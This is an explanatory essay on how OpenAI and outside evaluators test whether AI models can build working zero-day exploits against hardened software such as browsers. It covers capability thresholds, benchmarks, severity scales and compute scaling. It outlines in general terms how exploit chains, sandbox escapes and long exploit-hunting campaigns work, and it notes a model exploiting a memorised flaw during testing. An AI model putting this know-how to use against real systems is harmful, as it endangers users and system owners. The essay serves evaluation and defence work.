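# Testing whether AI models can produce working zero-day exploits of critical severity against hardened open-source software

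## What the test asks and where it comes from

Before releasing their strongest models, AI developers test whether the models can attack computer systems. One of the hardest of these tests is whether a model can find a previously unknown flaw in widely used, well-defended software and turn it into a working attack. The *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in April 2026, says that GPT-5.5 could not produce a functional exploit of critical severity in any of the tested software projects in their standard configurations. OpenAI took this failure as evidence that GPT-5.5 was below the highest level on the company's scale of cyber capability, and released it under the safeguards for the next level down.

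Several words in that result have narrower meanings in computer security than in ordinary speech, and an invented program helps to keep them apart.

### From a flaw to a full chain

Suppose a program named Lantern opens picture files that people receive by email. Because of a programming mistake, it writes more data into memory than it has set aside for the picture when it opens one rare type of file. This mistake is a vulnerability. It may have no effect for years, because ordinary pictures do not trigger it. While Lantern's maintainers do not know about it, it is a zero-day, and no fix exists. Once someone discloses or repairs it, it becomes an N-day. An N-day still endangers people who have not updated their software, and it is convenient for benchmark builders because the flaw is already documented.

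If a user opens a damaged picture and Lantern crashes, the crash alone doesn't show that an attacker could gain anything by it. Some crashes come from the tools researchers use to watch the program, and others only let an attacker shut Lantern down. Researchers therefore treat a crash as a sign of a possible flaw whose effect on security they have yet to show.

The lead becomes more serious once a researcher can control what goes wrong. A carefully chosen picture might make Lantern reveal part of its memory, change a value stored there, or jump to the wrong place in its instructions. Each of these is an exploitation primitive, a limited but controlled ability that falls short of a complete attack. OpenAI calls these kinds of primitive disclosure, mutation and control flow corruption.

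An exploit puts such powers to use. In Lantern's case, it would be a picture file that makes the program do something it should forbid, such as run an attacker's commands. This may still give the attacker little access, because hardened software has layered defences as well as a long history of security testing. One common layer is a sandbox, which isolates a compromised program from the rest of the computer. To reach the user's other files, the attacker would need a further exploit against the sandbox, and perhaps another against the operating system. A full chain combines exploits to get past every layer and reach the attacker's final goal.

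The phrase "standard configurations" also matters because an attack that would fail on ordinary users' machines may succeed if a tester turns the sandbox off or builds Lantern with unusual options.

### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI takes its capability levels from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The policy dates from December 2023, and OpenAI applied the thresholds in the second version, from April 2025, to GPT-5.5. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the use of AI to speed up AI research, with High and Critical thresholds for each.

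OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It might do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, when equipped with tools, it can find unknown flaws and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many of the hardened systems the real world depends on, without human intervention. The second is that it can invent new ways of attacking hardened targets and carry them out from start to finish when a user gives it only a general goal.

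OpenAI's High and Critical levels can both involve zero-days. In December 2025 OpenAI described High as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". By these descriptions, the levels differ in how many systems the model can defeat and how little help it needs, but the descriptions give no number for either. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the framework's second version, objected early on that the High cyber threshold "sounds pretty vague" and that the Critical one sounds "extremely high".

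The word "critical" can describe either a flaw or a model. Security teams grade each flaw by the damage it allows, and critical is the top grade. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale from 0 to 10, it begins at 9.0. A flaw in Lantern that let a stranger take over the whole computer might earn that grade, but one that merely closed the program would not. The Critical threshold applies to models. OpenAI uses both senses in the GPT-5.5 card, which mentions "critical severity exploits" and a "Critical-level outcome", and it does not say which severity scale it meant.

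The test is only loosely connected to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Producing one critical-severity exploit would not be enough for a model to cross the threshold, because OpenAI's definition requires exploits in many systems without human help. But a model that cannot produce such an exploit in any hardened target does not reach "all severity levels", so it fails the first condition. OpenAI drew this inference for GPT-5.5, and its strength depends on how likely the test was to elicit the ability if the model had it.

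These definitions may soon change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, announced that the company would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a rewrite already in progress. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* added that the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. None of these announcements seems to have reworded the cyber thresholds, and the old levels remain in use. On 5 November, CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported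 that OpenAI had rated that model Critical and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, High.

### Why a laboratory needs a rule-out

A rule-out uses a failed attempt as evidence that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI needs one because its High and Critical thresholds carry very different obligations. OpenAI can build and sell a High model, but it requires security controls against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before outside customers get access, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, and its policy is to halt further development until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

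The lower rating, High, allowed OpenAI to put GPT-5.5 on general release with safeguards in place. The company trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and used automated systems to monitor its conversations. It reserved some work, including large-scale automated searches for flaws and the chaining of exploits, for customers whose identity it had verified through a programme named Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI did the same in July for its next family of models. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also rates these models High, on the grounds that they could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets.

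A month later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Preliminary results were too strong to exclude it, though OpenAI had not concluded that Astra was Critical. In response, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted network and tool access, strengthened the protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. This pause was narrower than the halt that the framework prescribes for a model that has reached the threshold, but eleven days later OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold. It also reported that its expanded monitoring used computation equal to roughly 20% of the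 computation being monitored. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model.

If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below Critical, it will develop and distribute a Critical model under protections meant for a weaker one. Needlessly suspecting that a model is Critical uses up time and computing power and reduces sales, so a developer has some reason to prefer the conclusion that it is not. Both considerations favour a test that a Critical model would be likely to pass.

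### Why the older tests could no longer supply it

An easy test can rule out a capability only while models fail it. A model that cannot break into a simple practice network is very unlikely to defeat a modern browser. Success on the practice network, however, doesn't show whether the model could defeat the browser. By April 2026, models were mostly passing OpenAI's established cyber tests, so those tests could mostly no longer rule out harder attacks.

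Capture-the-flag challenges are contest puzzles in which the player must break a prepared program or cipher to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI used publicly available puzzles of professional difficulty and gave the model a Linux computer with common attack tools already installed. It ran each puzzle sixteen times and reported pass@12, under which a puzzle counts as solved if at least one of twelve attempts succeeds. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. GPT-5.5 then saturated the test, scoring so near the top that a better model could hardly score higher, so OpenAI did not run the puzzles on GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting in which the same model uses more computation in parallel.

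CVE-Bench comes closer to real software. Models must find and exploit real flaws in web applications inside a closed environment. The flaws come from CVE, the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. OpenAI was able to run 34 of the 40 challenges and withheld the applications' source code, so the model had to probe them from outside. It used the benchmark's "zero-day" setting, in which the model receives no description of the flaw. The name is misleading because every flaw in the set is an N-day. OpenAI's own security experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward, and the company used the benchmark mainly to measure consistency, by counting how often a single attempt succeeded. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than earlier models, but even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could exploit unknown flaws in hardened software.

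The cyber ranges are the most instructive case because GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of them and was still rated below Critical. A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which the model must plan an attack and chain several exploits together to reach a goal. OpenAI allowed sixteen trials of each of its fifteen scenarios and counted a scenario as passed if one trial succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 53.33% of the scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex 80%, GPT-5.4 Thinking 73.33%, and GPT-5.5 93.33%, or fourteen of the fifteen. GPT-5.5 failed only the scenario that required forging a trusted certificate and redirecting network traffic to steal a key. With only one scenario left to pass, the ranges could no longer distinguish a slightly stronger model from a far stronger one.

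The scoring was generous, since one success in sixteen trials doesn't show reliable skill. The more important limit is that the scenarios test patience and planning with familiar weaknesses. OpenAI built them around vulnerabilities and misconfigurations that an attacker would be likely to meet in practice, and one scenario explicitly calls for using a known vulnerability. OpenAI attributed the higher pass rate to GPT-5.5's persistence. It argued that the model still fell short of the second Critical condition, novel attack strategies against hardened targets, but had to rely on other evaluations for evidence, in which the model had done poorly at finding and exploiting new flaws.

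GPT-5.5 still failed some outside tests. Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for AI laboratories, found that it solved all of the single-skill challenges but only 7 of the 11 longer operations. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts and failed on a simulated industrial control system. According to OpenAI, the institute's simulations rely on common weaknesses such as unpatched software and reused credentials, and omit many of the defences that real networks have. Failures in them are therefore only indirect evidence about whether the model can produce zero-day exploits against hardened software.

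For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an evaluation named VulnLMP, which tests the model on widely deployed, hardened software projects, including browsers, whose source code it can read. The model gets a large amount of test-time compute (computation used while working on a task rather than during training). It works through a harness, a surrounding program that supplies tools and keeps many lines of investigation running in parallel over days. Because there is no answer key for unknown flaws, OpenAI relies on verifiers outside the model's control to decide whether a claimed result is real. A crash counts only as a lead, and stronger credit requires reproducible evidence that the verifier has confirmed. GPT-5.5 achieved controlled primitives in some of these targets but never a full exploit chain.

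## Choosing hardened software with no known answer

How much a failure in VulnLMP reveals about a model depends first on the software the model had to attack.

### What hardening does to an attacker's task

Developers harden software partly by removing flaws before attackers find them. Their main automated method is fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones make it misbehave. Large projects fuzz continuously, often with sanitizers, which report memory errors as they happen. Fuzzing removes the flaws that are easiest to find, so attackers have to look for ones that appear only under unusual combinations of conditions. Code review, in which a second developer reads each change before it enters the program, catches mistakes visible in the change itself. The mistakes that survive often depend on how distant parts of the program interact.

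Bug bounties pay outside researchers to report flaws. OpenAI puts the public bounty value of the V8 flaws in one benchmark at 1.5 million, without naming the currency. V8 is the engine in Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript programs embedded in web pages. An attacker who studies V8 competes with these researchers and may lose a half-finished exploit if one of them reports the same flaw first.

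Other measures make the remaining flaws harder to exploit. Operating systems load a program's code and data at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who can change memory often needs a way to read it as well. Processors can block data from running as instructions, so an attacker can't simply hide a program inside a picture. Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, adds a protection named MiraclePtr against use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Under Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*, a use-after-free flaw that MiraclePtr covers is an ordinary bug and no longer a security issue. Chromium's developers also make the browser crash on purpose in exceptional circumstances, such as when memory runs out, so most of its crashes don't indicate a vulnerability.

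Separating a program's privileges limits what an attacker gains by compromising one part of it. Chrome, for example, runs as several processes. A renderer process handles web page content inside a sandbox, with few permissions. The browser process has the user's full privileges and carries out sensitive operations, such as opening files, that the renderer is not allowed to perform. An attacker who takes over a renderer through a malicious page can run code there, but to get further they need another flaw that is reachable from the renderer, either in a more privileged process or in the operating system.

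OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training in security work, found two unknown flaws in the V8 engine. The first gave control over memory only within V8's heap sandbox, which keeps a corrupted script away from the rest of the process. The second allowed an escape from the heap sandbox. An attacker with both could run code in the renderer but would still have to get past the browser's own sandbox.

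A single flaw is occasionally enough. If a web page can directly corrupt memory in the browser process, the attacker may gain the user's full privileges. Browsers separate processes largely to keep web content away from code that has those privileges.

### How severity is graded

Public scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where critical means 9.0 to 10.0, usually reflect only a flaw's innate characteristics. The scale also has environmental metrics, which adjust a score to the organisation that runs the software, but the US government's National Vulnerability Database does not supply them. The database's guide, *Vulnerability Metrics*, states that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". When a maintainer announces a flaw without details, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10.0, so some critical scores reflect missing information.

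Chromium grades flaws in its browser by what an attacker would gain. A Critical flaw lets the attacker read or write anything on the computer that the user could. A flaw that only lets the attacker run code inside the sandbox is High. Sandbox escapes that require an already compromised renderer are usually High too. Medium covers limited leaks of information that could help another exploit, and Low covers flaws with a very narrow effect or extreme mitigating factors. A chain of flaws that ends with code running outside the sandbox is Critical, even if each flaw in it has a lower grade.

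The same flaw can get different severity grades on different platforms. Chrome's graphics process runs in a sandbox on some platforms but not on others. Chromium grades memory corruption in this process as Critical if the process has no sandbox and a web page can reach it directly. If the process is sandboxed, Chromium grades the same flaw as High because the attacker still has to escape the sandbox.

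Grades for the same flaw can differ much more when they come from different scales. Around the start of July 2026, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed three Chrome flaws that could each allow a sandbox escape. All three had a CVSS score of 9.6, which is critical on that scale. Chromium's scale also has a Critical grade, but Chromium had graded the flaws Low (*CVE-2026-14101*, 2026), Medium (*CVE-2026-14387*, 2026) and High (*CVE-2026-14392*, 2026). The Low flaw helps only attackers who have already taken over the renderer, and only on a Mac.

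OpenAI does not say which severity scale it used, so it is unclear what would have counted as the critical-severity exploit that GPT-5.5 failed to produce. If it used CVSS scores like these, a working exploit for one sandbox escape might have been enough. On Chromium's scale, the model would usually have needed a full chain, and it could have taken over a renderer and still failed. The failure is stronger evidence of weakness if OpenAI used CVSS, because more results would have counted as success. OpenAI may have meant something closer to Chromium's scale, since it describes the missing result as a "functional full chain exploit or another verifier-confirmed Critical-level outcome".

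### Why OpenAI tests current software

A benchmark built on known flaws guarantees that there is something to find, and it often gives the model a description of the flaw as well. In current software there may be nothing to find, and the model must decide where to look and when to give up, as an attacker would. OpenAI used the same kind of target in an internal test of GPT-5.6-Cyber. It gave models the current release of an open-source project, asked for proof-of-concept exploits with the greatest possible impact, and scored the models on the severity of their findings and on how accurately they judged that severity.

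Testing on current software also guards against memorisation. Language models train on public text, which can include reports of old flaws and published exploits for them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known V8 flaws. Astra scored 100% on it even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. In one task, Astra received the description and patch of a flaw catalogued in 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled another V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to run its own code. OpenAI warned that such contamination might have inflated the score.

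To check, OpenAI built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still exploited them to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so memorised exploits for those flaws cannot explain its advantage. But a set like this becomes outdated, because the next model may have trained on reports of the same flaws. A zero-day has no published solution to memorise. A model may still use what it learned from researchers' exploits of similar flaws in the same program, but human attackers use such knowledge too.

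Real targets also match the wording of the Critical threshold more closely, which concerns zero-day exploits in "hardened real-world critical systems". ExploitBench leaves much of V8's ordinary hardening in place but runs the engine outside a full Chrome renderer, so even a perfect score does not show that a model could take over a user's computer. VulnLMP's targets are not an exact match either. Browsers are used almost everywhere, but critical systems presumably also include industrial and financial ones that run specialised, closed software.

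### What an unknown answer costs

Without an answer key, testers don't know how many exploitable flaws a target contains. If a model finds none, there may have been none within its reach, or it may have missed many. Testers can therefore report only what the model found, whereas with a set of known flaws they could report the percentage it exploited. Software can contain more flaws than its reputation for security suggests. In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 flaws that could lead to privilege escalation in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. That count is OpenAI's own, and it doesn't show how many flaws remain.

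The targets also change. Chromium aims to get fixes to all Chrome users in under 30 days for Critical flaws and under 60 for High ones, or within seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. OpenAI published its April and July cards eleven weeks apart. In that time, developers can fix many of a browser's known serious flaws and add new code that contains new ones. Maintainers also fix the flaws that testers report, so those an earlier model found may be gone from the version used to test a later model.

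Scores from different months are therefore hard to compare. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test on current products, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%), according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 (about 15%) on a later snapshot of the test. Astra solved 86 of the same 226 (about 38%). Astra's rate was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's original rate, but about two and a half times its rate on the same snapshot.

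A target's difficulty is also hard to predict. Irregular groups its challenges by predicted difficulty, and on the later snapshot GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the Hard ones but only 14% of the Easy ones.

### What OpenAI discloses about its targets

OpenAI described VulnLMP's targets only as widely deployed, hardened projects, including browsers, with source code available and in standard configurations. It repeated this description almost word for word in July. It did not name the projects, give their number or versions, or explain how it chose them. Naming them could direct attackers to software with unfixed flaws, but that risk hardly justifies withholding the number of projects or the rule for selecting them. In September OpenAI retired VulnLMP in favour of other benchmarks and assessments led by human experts. It described the experts' targets just as briefly, as a hardened browser and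 operating system.

The number of projects tested matters because the Critical threshold concerns exploits in many systems. Suppose a model could defeat one hardened project in five. If OpenAI had picked three projects at random, the model would have failed against all three about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). With twenty projects, it would have failed against all of them only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). A system card reporting that the model defeated none of the tested projects would therefore be weak evidence if there were three projects and fairly strong evidence if there were twenty.

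The calculation assumes that OpenAI chose its targets at random, which it may not have done. If it picked only the best-defended browsers, a success would have been impressive, but a failure would be little evidence about databases or phones. In August, GPT-5.6-Cyber found three critical vulnerabilities in a popular database, including a remote path to code execution. OpenAI nonetheless rated that model below the Critical threshold, and a month earlier it had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not produce a critical-severity exploit in any tested project. The two reports are compatible because GPT-5.6-Cyber had extra training, a vulnerability is not yet a working exploit, and the database may not have been among VulnLMP's targets. Without a selection rule, outsiders cannot tell how much the last explanation matters.

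Access to source code makes the model's work easier. The model can trace where outside data enters the program, build a version with sanitizers, and search past fixes for mistakes that developers may have repeated elsewhere. Without the source, it must probe the software from outside, as in CVE-Bench, or reverse-engineer the program's logic from its compiled form. Strong models can sometimes reverse-engineer software. Irregular reports that Astra did so with parts of an up-to-date mobile device and found a flaw that let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them.

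Giving a model the source code is realistic for open-source targets, because attackers can download the same code. It also makes a failure more informative, since a model that cannot exploit a program with the source is unlikely to exploit it without the source. This inference applies only to the same program, because a closed product that few outsiders have examined may contain easier flaws. OpenAI's description of VulnLMP does not indicate that it covered any such products.

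The restriction to standard configurations excludes results like one from FrontierCyber, where Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. Astra exploited the JavaScript engine and ran code inside the affected process, but on an ordinary browser it would also have needed a sandbox escape. Chromium also gives lower severity ratings to attacks that depend on unusual settings. One flaw that corrupts memory in the browser process is rated only Medium because it requires user interaction and a setting that is off by default. Flaws that cannot affect users by default are exempt from Chromium's usual repair deadlines.

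Many real installations are not standard, though. Companies switch on optional features, add extensions, keep old versions for compatibility, or weaken one defence so that another product will work. OpenAI's result does not cover exploits that work only in such installations, and its wording leaves open whether GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol produced any. Some programs also have no single standard configuration. For example, Chrome's graphics process has a sandbox only on some platforms, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a critical-severity exploit on one ordinary computer and a less severe one on another. OpenAI does not say which platforms it used.

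## Why the test spends so much computation

Hardened software has few easy flaws left, so a model must usually examine a lot of code before it finds anything, and most of its early findings do not lead to a working exploit. OpenAI therefore runs VulnLMP as a series of long campaigns.

### How a campaign proceeds

OpenAI lists the tasks in a campaign without giving their order, but most of them depend on earlier ones. The model first has to choose an attack surface, a part of the program that outside data can reach. In Lantern, the invented picture viewer, this could be the code that opens one type of picture. A browser engine has millions of lines of code, too many to study closely, so the model has to guess where mistakes are likely to have survived.

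The harness then starts several investigations in parallel. One might examine how Lantern reads an old image format while another examines how it reuses memory. Most will find nothing, and nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed.

To test its ideas, the model often has to build tools specific to the target. Lantern would reject most random data as not being a picture, so the model might instead write a small program that produces almost valid pictures. It might also compile Lantern with sanitizers.

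When an input causes a crash, the model runs it again to check that the crash recurs. It then reduces the input to the smallest version that still causes the crash, which makes the cause easier to find. GPT-5.5 did both in VulnLMP and wrote analyses of the underlying mistakes.

Next, the model has to decide which leads to drop. It may take a long investigation to establish that a crash is of no further use to an attacker. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 344 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine. They measured computation in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and found that GPT-5.5 used more than twice as many on failed runs as on successful ones. Nearly every line of investigation fails in an open-ended search, so dead ends can use up most of the token budget. OpenAI reported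 in July that GPT-5.6 Sol needed fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 to recognise promising leads and dead ends, so it should be able to examine more of a target on the same budget.

The model can then concentrate on the few remaining leads and try to turn them into controlled primitives, then into an exploit. This work is harder to divide among parallel investigations than the search was, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

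### Longer runs and more runs

A model can use extra computation to reason for longer before it acts, which helps with a single hard step such as working out why memory became corrupted. It can also make more attempts, each starting from the beginning, which helps if an early wrong choice has spoiled a run.

Running agents in parallel takes fewer days, but it doesn't save tokens if the agents work separately. If they share their findings, one agent's discovery can also spare the others some work.

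To persist for several days, a model has to continue the same investigation, but a long campaign produces far more text than the model can consider at once. The harness therefore has to preserve what matters, for example by replacing older material with a summary. If the summary omits why the model abandoned an idea, the model may spend another day on it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if a fixed token budget were divided among ten independent runs instead of spent on one long run. It covers six models and five benchmarks from outside cybersecurity. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that models answered without tools, the success rate rose from 41.7% with one long run to 60.6% with ten short ones. On TerminalBench, where models carry out tasks on a computer, it rose only from 65.7%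 to 72.0%, and the short runs overtook the long one only when the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before it had got far enough. Newer models generally gained less from dividing the budget, and on a set of hard mathematics problems three of them did worse.

Exploit development resembles the computer tasks more than the exam questions, because a model must build on what it has already done to the target. This favours long runs, at least once there is a lead to pursue. However, the comparison included no cyber tasks and used only one simple harness. VulnLMP combines parallel investigations with persistence, but OpenAI does not say how it divides computation between them.

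### What repeated attempts can reveal

Suppose that each attempt on a target has probability p of producing a working exploit, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one tells us nothing about the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a working exploit, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is called pass@k, and a tester can achieve it if a verifier can pick out the success. When p is 1%, ten attempts have a less than 10% chance of producing a success, and a tester who stopped there would probably conclude that the model lacked the ability. The chance rises to about 63% with 100 attempts and about 95% with 300. When p is only 0.1%, 300 attempts give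 about a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

An attacker may need only one working exploit, which they can then use against many victims. A model that fails 99 times in 100 can still be dangerous if someone is willing to pay for several hundred attempts.

Real attempts on one target are not independent, because they involve the same model and the same software. If the target contains no flaw that the model can exploit, every attempt will fail. A model that misses a certain kind of flaw on one attempt will probably miss it on the next.

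Suppose there is an even chance that the model can never exploit a given target, and that otherwise each attempt has a 2% chance of success. The average chance of success on a single attempt is still 1%, but the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is now only about 43% after 100 attempts and just under 50% after 300. Further attempts add almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining failures are on targets the model cannot exploit.

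The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5 on narrow, expert-level cyber tasks. According to OpenAI, the model scored 66.7% ± 15.9 with one attempt and 90.5% ± 12.9 with five. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% ± 19.2 with one and 71.4% ± 19.8 with five. If GPT-5.5 had a two-in-three chance of solving every task, five independent attempts would have raised its score to 99.6%. Its actual score was lower, which suggests that a few tasks were much harder for it than the rest, although the margin of error is wide enough to include 99.6%. In July, OpenAI reported AISI's score for GPT-5.5 on expert tasks as 85.0% ± 11.6, but did not state how many attempts this allowed, so it is not comparable with either earlier score.

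Returns also diminished in *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent studies a patch to a compiled program to find the flaw it fixes, then tries to exploit that flaw. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made three runs on each of 20 tasks. The exploit rate was 11.7% for one run, 20.0% for the best of two and 25.0% for the best of three. If every run had an independent 11.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 22% for two runs and 31% for three. Going from one run to three tripled the average cost per task from $35.53 to $106.59, but only slightly more than doubled the success rate. The percentages imply that seven of the 60 runs succeeded, on five different tasks. Three runs per task are too few to tell whether more runs would have solved any of the other fifteen.

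Attempts are more useful when they differ from one another. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 46 of 104 SpiderMonkey tasks, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 29. Only 20 tasks were solved by both, so together the two systems solved 55. On V8, Codex submitted 100 candidate inputs and Claude Code submitted 927, nearly all of which failed to crash the engine, but Claude Code's broader search reached some flaws that Codex missed. On Linux, however, the stronger system solved almost everything the weaker one did.

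The investigations in a VulnLMP campaign all use the model under test, so they are likely to share some blind spots. An attacker could combine several developers' models and might succeed where each model alone would fail. OpenAI's thresholds apply to a single model, though, so a test with only that model fits their wording.

### How success changes with the token limit

AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million tokens per attempt at a narrow task and up to 100 million per attempt at a cyber range. OpenAI reported that performance was still improving at both limits. The scores above are therefore lower bounds on what the model could have achieved with more computation. In April, AISI had observed the same on its cyber ranges with Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and expected further gains beyond 100 million tokens.

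Experiments with other models followed the same pattern. AISI and Irregular ran recent models with much larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. To illustrate the risk, AISI imagined a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five points per doubling. Early doublings need few extra tokens, but going from 50 million to 100 million needs as many as the whole budget up to that point.

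McFadyen and colleagues examined whether models had stopped improving by the largest token budget in their data. They counted a curve as nearly flat if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, none of the ten models had a nearly flat curve at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, apparently because it was too weak to get further. A newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps. A flat curve may therefore mean that a model has reached its limit or that it has little of the test left to solve.

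A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. It estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models could complete cyber tasks of about two hours 80% of the time. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about fourteen hours.

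The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 20 million would have recorded no completions and could not have told from that result that success was close. VulnLMP could have the same problem. If a full chain against a hardened browser would take an expert several weeks, AISI's estimate suggests that a model might need billions of tokens for that line of work alone. Partial results, such as the number of steps a model reaches on a range or the controlled primitives it achieves in VulnLMP, can give some warning before it completes an attack.

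AISI's figures may not transfer fully to VulnLMP. Each AISI task has a known solution, and in the runs that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the models received feedback on whether they had succeeded. Additional tokens cannot help if a VulnLMP target has no flaw that the model could exploit. AISI also warns that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty and that the relationship may change as models become more efficient. These limits don't justify a small token budget, because a tester cannot know in advance whether a target contains a flaw that only a long run would find.

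### The harness changes the result

Even a very large budget helps little if the harness wastes it. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in several harnesses on the same ten vulnerability-discovery tasks. The model solved all ten for a total of $8.58 with OpenCode, but only five for $49.34 with Cybench's harness and five for $21.06 with EnIGMA. Cybench and EnIGMA cut off old parts of the record of the run when it becomes too long. This may have forced the model to repeat earlier analysis, although the experiment did not isolate that cause.

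A tester who used only the Cybench harness might have concluded that the model could do half of these tasks and needed a larger budget to do more. A better harness would have doubled the score for about a sixth of the cost. Ten tasks are too few to estimate rates precisely, but a difference this large on the same tasks is still meaningful.

An improvement to one harness may not help another. In the same study, a cost-saving method named PAgent raised Codex's success rate from 80% to 100% and reduced its cost from $21.43 to $17.00. Applied to EnIGMA, the method lowered the success rate from 50% to 30% and slightly raised the cost. A laboratory therefore has to tune the harness to the model it is testing, or a new model may look weak because its harness was designed for an older one.

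Time limits can also affect which system appears stronger. Lee and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each flaw. Opus 4.6 solved 22.3% of the 103 V8 flaws, but it ran out of time on 67 of them and solved 61.1% of the rest. GPT-5.5 solved 47.6% and ran out of time once. The overall score therefore partly measures speed, which matters little to an attacker who can wait a week. Opus might still have scored lower than GPT-5.5 with more time, since the flaws it finished may have been the easier ones.

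Higher spending did not indicate greater ability either. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code cost $71.58 per flaw solved, and GPT-5.5 in Codex cost $19.23. The systems differed in both model and harness, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap. But they do show that a dollar budget alone is a poor measure of how thoroughly a model searched.

### Matching a well-funded attacker

OpenAI's Critical threshold sets no limit on what an exploit may cost. The harms the company wants to prevent are very large, and the most likely attackers include governments and wealthy criminal groups. A test that stops after an afternoon is weak evidence of what an attacker who can pay for a month of computation could do. McFadyen and colleagues similarly take results at high budgets to indicate what well-resourced attackers could achieve, and results at low budgets to indicate what people with less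 money could.

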